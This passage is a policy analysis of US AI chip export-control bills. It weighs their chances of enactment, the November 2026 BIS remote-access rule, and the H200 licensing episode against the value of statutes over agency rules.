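Most of the chip bills that advanced did so by large majorities. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22, and its Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2. On 22 April 2026 the committee approved sixteen chip-related bills that have gone no further, and fifteen of them won at least 84 percent of the votes.

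That consistency is a problem for the second premise, because if nearly every chip bill wins by a wide margin, the margin does not show which ones will become law. Three chip measures cleared a committee in the 118th Congress, each with no more than three votes against. All three expired, though a revised version of one, the transparency bill, became law in the next Congress. The Senate passed the investment rules 91–6 in 2023, but they did not become law until 2025, after a voice vote.

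The 119th Congress does not yet have a final success rate because most of its bills are still pending. Of its 23 chip measures that got past introduction, one is law, or 4 percent. The figure will be 17 percent if the president signs a defense bill containing all three of the proposed chip bills and no other measure advances. Passing a full chamber seems to improve a bill's odds of becoming law, but the evidence is thin. Only two stand-alone chip bills that passed a chamber have reached a final outcome. The transparency act became law, and the first Remote Access Security Act expired.

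535.fyi put the chance of H.R. 8284, the bill to open up BIS licensing policy, passing the House at about 14 percent. The odds were low almost entirely because the House was unlikely to hold a vote, not because members were likely to vote the bill down. The forecast of a 9 percent chance of enactment implies that the bill would have at most a 63 percent chance of becoming law if it passed the House.

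These forecasts come from one model and cover one bill, but they fit the history of the committee's other bills and suggest weakening the second premise. A large majority shows that a bill would probably pass if leaders scheduled it, but it is weak evidence of whether they will. Better signs that a bill will become law are decisions by the few people who control the schedule or the negotiations, such as Senate Banking Chairman Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December, which Politico, quoted by Political Wire, called significant.

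Cosponsors are weaker evidence of progress than votes. Signing on to a bill requires almost nothing of a member, and sponsors recruit cosponsors in pairs, one from each party, to make a bill look bipartisan. The rewritten GAIN AI Act had three sponsors from each party and got no further than referral to committee.

#### Why bills in the defense act need their own rate

Calculating a success rate by tracking bill numbers will miscount measures enacted through the annual defense act. The fiscal 2026 act became law as S. 1071, which began as an unrelated bill, while the Senate's own defense bill, S. 2296, was never enacted. Tracking by number would also count the FIGHT China Act, the 2025 version of the investment rules, as a failure, although a revised version of its text is law.

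A stand-alone bill has to get floor time in both chambers. For a provision in the defense bill to become law, negotiators have to keep it in the text and the whole bill has to be enacted. If the defense bill had a 95 percent chance of enactment, a provision with a 90 percent chance of staying in the text would have an 86 percent chance of becoming law, while one with a 25 percent chance of staying would have a 24 percent chance. The size of the vote for the defense bill affects both provisions equally, so it doesn't show which is more likely to become law.

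There is no good estimate of the chance that a provision stays in the final defense bill. The Senate included investment rules in the bills it passed in 2023 and 2025, and added the GAIN AI Act and a housing package to the 2025 bill. Negotiators kept one of the four. These cases drew attention because people fought over them, so the rate for all provisions is probably higher. The rate also depends on timing. The GAIN AI Act was in one chamber's bill in October. According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had agreed to the three current chip bills in December, which is a much later and safer point.

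The three measures are also moving through Congress together. If they survive, the number of enacted chip measures will rise by three in a single day, even though the negotiators will have made something closer to one decision.

The defense bill is less certain to become law than usual this year. The House passed its version 216–212, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House rule for the debate also provided for attaching the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification requirements for voters. President Trump had said that he would sign no other legislation until that act reached his desk, and Senate Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass it. Dropping the act would improve the defense bill's chances in the Senate, but Trump might then refuse to sign the bill. It would be a surprise if the defense bill failed, but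 that possibility adds to the risks the chip bills already face.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act is the best candidate for a bill that affected policy without becoming law. On 16 November 2026, ten months after the House passed it for the second time, BIS filed a rule on the same subject. The rule took effect three days later, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027. Commerce issued it as an "interim final" rule, which let it skip most of the usual process, and cited ECRA as its authority for omitting prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

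The main provision requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in a single data center or across linked ones.

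A chip with a TPP of 16,000 is slightly more powerful than an H200, and 750 of them reach the threshold. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 such chips in each of two European data centers. Each site supplies 8 million units, so neither reaches the threshold. If the operator networks the sites to work as one system, they supply 16 million units together, and shipping more chips to them for this customer requires a license. Morrison Foerster expects operators to consider whether to keep such customers' computing separate.

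Johnson describes the restriction as applying to data centers in embargoed countries. On Morrison Foerster's closer reading, a data center anywhere, including in Europe or the Gulf, can need a license because of who its customers are.

The rule applies to some chips that are already abroad. If an operator bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the change of use can require a license. Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

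| | BIS rule | Remote Access Security Act, as the House passed it |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a license | Shipping or transferring chips, or changing their use, for a data center with certain customers | Network access itself, if Commerce decides to require one |
| Whose access matters | Companies based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries | Any foreign person in a different place from the chip |
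| Threshold | 12 million TPP | A finding by the secretary of a serious risk |
| Duty to tell Congress | None reported | Commerce must inform two committees before it regulates |
| When it restricts anyone | Since 19 November 2026 | Only after Commerce makes a finding and writes a regulation |
| Who can undo it | BIS, by another rule | Congress can repeal the power, and BIS can decline to use it |

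The bill and the rule address the same subject but share little content. BIS could not have copied a threshold, a list of countries or an exemption from the bill, because the bill has none. If the bill influenced the rule, it did so by marking remote access as a problem that Commerce had to address. The rule is also stricter today than the bill would be on the day it was signed.

#### Who gets the credit

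None of the published explanations for the rule credits the bill. BIS (2026) attributes both the text and the order to write it to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and cosponsored the bill, had the most obvious reason to claim credit for Congress. His statement in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) praises the rule for closing a loophole but does not mention the bill.

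Much of the press attributed the rule to the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, and Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, treats it as one of the scandal's few good consequences. The rule's new license requirement for five countries, including Singapore, fits this explanation especially well, because the scandal involved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

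The scandal cannot explain why officials started work on remote access, however. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a rule was already in progress by late August. Its *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics in Congress and elsewhere.

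Two other explanations for the November rule have little to do with the bill. BIS had promised in May 2025 to replace the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, and the November rule can be read as partly keeping that promise, though late. Morrison Foerster includes "predictions of intense congressional oversight" in the rule's background, which would give Congress a role through hearings and subpoenas, whatever happened to its bills.

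Congress probably had some influence, since the House had twice shown Commerce, in votes that passed by large margins, that it saw remote access as a problem. But the first vote was in September 2024, more than two years before the rule, so the votes alone were not enough. Most plausibly, officials already wanted a rule and the scandal made it urgent. Any estimate of how much the bill added would be a guess.

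### The H200 decision

If pending bills restrain the executive, they should have done so in the dispute over Nvidia's H200. The sequence was:

- **October 2025.** The Senate passed a defense bill containing the GAIN AI Act, which covered chips of this class.
- **8 December 2025.** President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, just after negotiators released a defense bill without the GAIN AI Act.
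- **19 December 2025.** Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act.
- **January 2026.** BIS moved H200-class chips to case-by-case review. In the same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill 42–2.
- **Through May 2026.** BIS approved sales to Chinese buyers, which reached more than 879,000 AI chips in all.

Banks introduced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act before the end of that period, and the House committee approved its large set of export control bills in April. Measured by momentum, this was one of the best half-years chip controls had ever had in Congress, but over the same months the government licensed the export of hundreds of thousands of powerful chips to China.

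The bills may still have had some influence. BIS made exporters certify that H200 sales would not leave American customers short, which echoes the GAIN AI Act. The approvals came to only about a quarter of what companies had asked to sell, perhaps partly because Congress was watching, though BIS's own conditions could also explain the gap. The administration also kept the ban on Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips, but Banks presents that as the president's existing policy. The last two possible effects are nearly impossible to check because they are sales that officials did not allow.

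The episode also complicates some of the praise for the November rule. Moolenaar said America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Three days later, Mast published the figures on approved sales. Both statements can be true, because the H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, but the same agency issued the rule and the approvals within a year, under the same statute.

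The two episodes suggest that pending bills have more effect when the executive already favors what they propose. When the White House wanted to allow H200 sales, committee votes did not stop it.

### What a statute adds to a rule

The most obvious advantage of a statute is that a president cannot withdraw it. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and rescinded most of it in November 2026, all without a vote in Congress. The H20 ban lasted about three months. A president can also offer to loosen a rule in trade talks with Beijing, whereas loosening a statutory ban would require Congress to agree.

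A statute can also give a control firmer legal ground. ECRA covers exports, reexports and transfers, and the November rule is meant to cover rented computing power by attaching conditions to those acts. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data center deployments "contestable", which suggests that companies may challenge them. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate the rental directly, without having to argue that a change of customers amounts to a transfer. This is the strongest remaining reason to pass the bill, even though the bill would not itself add a restriction.

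The drawback of a statute is that it is slow to pass and to change. Lawmakers introduced the first Remote Access Security Act in April 2024, and it is still not law after more than 31 months. The rule took less than three months to go from press reports that officials were drafting it to legal force. If engineers find a way to split work among unlinked data centers, BIS can lower the threshold within weeks, while Congress would be slow to update a threshold written into law.

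#### When a statute leaves the same discretion

Whether a statute adds to the president's obligations depends on its verbs. A useful check is whether the administration could lawfully keep doing everything it did before the signing.

Commerce could comply with the transparency act without changing export policy, as long as it also reports. The same is true of the Remote Access Security Act, because the secretary could decline to find a serious risk. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would require officials to investigate credible tips but not to refuse any license. ECRA is the oldest example, since "shall control" sounds mandatory but leaves the choice of items to the executive.

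The Chip Security Act is less open-ended because Commerce would have to require some security mechanism, but Rehman notes that the department would choose which kind. The same text would let one secretary require location checks on every chip and another require an annual audit.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit BIS's licensing authority the most. BIS could no longer license the most powerful chips for China, for 18 months in the reported version. It could still license H200-class chips, but on stricter terms. Under the April 2026 Senate text, officials would have to certify that the buyer had not supported China's military. Alibaba and Tencent, which together received approval for 225,000 chips, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so certifying either would put Commerce in open disagreement with the Defense Department. Trade on that scale could continue only if officials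 were willing to sign such certifications, or if negotiators have softened the requirement.

Some critics still wanted Congress to act after the November rule. A week after BIS announced it, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". The December defense package seems to include language on remote access, so the rule has not ended demand for a law, though opponents of new legislation might have hoped it would.

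### Export and domestic bills under each test

By the enactment test, Congress has produced one export law and no law on domestic oversight of frontier AI. This is a small difference of degree, because the export law, the transparency act, gives Congress information and restricts nobody. If only laws that limit what a company may sell or release counted, the total would be zero in both areas. Enacting a defense act that includes the AI OVERWATCH Act would make the difference one in kind, because Congress would for the first time have taken a decision about particular AI chips away from the executive.

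Momentum separates the two subjects more clearly, with 26 chip export measures past introduction against four domestic AI bills. But the gap is recent. In the 118th Congress, three measures on each subject cleared a committee, and none became law in that Congress. The subjects do not differ in cosponsors either. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill to put binding duties on AI developers, had three sponsors from each party, just like the rewritten GAIN AI Act. The domestic bills have not had a vote by a full chamber. Such a vote matters because someone who controls the floor has to choose to spend time on the bill, but a single afternoon of votes under suspension of the rules could erase the difference.

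Chip bills and AI testing bills come closest to differing in kind when progress is measured by effect on policy. A stalled chip bill can still matter because BIS already has statutory authority to act on the same subject immediately, and in November it issued a 132-page rule. No agency has similar authority to act on a stalled AI testing bill. The government's testing center depends on voluntary agreements, so even officials who fully agreed with the FRONTIER Act could not carry out its main duties without Congress.

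The nearest substitute is export law, which BIS used in June 2026 when its letter led Anthropic to suspend access to two models. The November rule tightened the controls on chips but removed the export control category for AI model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. Commerce can still send letters to individual companies, but it gave up a general rule covering the models.

This difference could also make enactment more urgent for domestic bills than for export bills. The government keeps broad export powers even if an export bill fails, though a president may or may not use them. When a domestic bill fails, federal officials still have to rely on persuasion, purchasing conditions and the occasional use of a law written for exports, while binding duties on developers come from states such as California.
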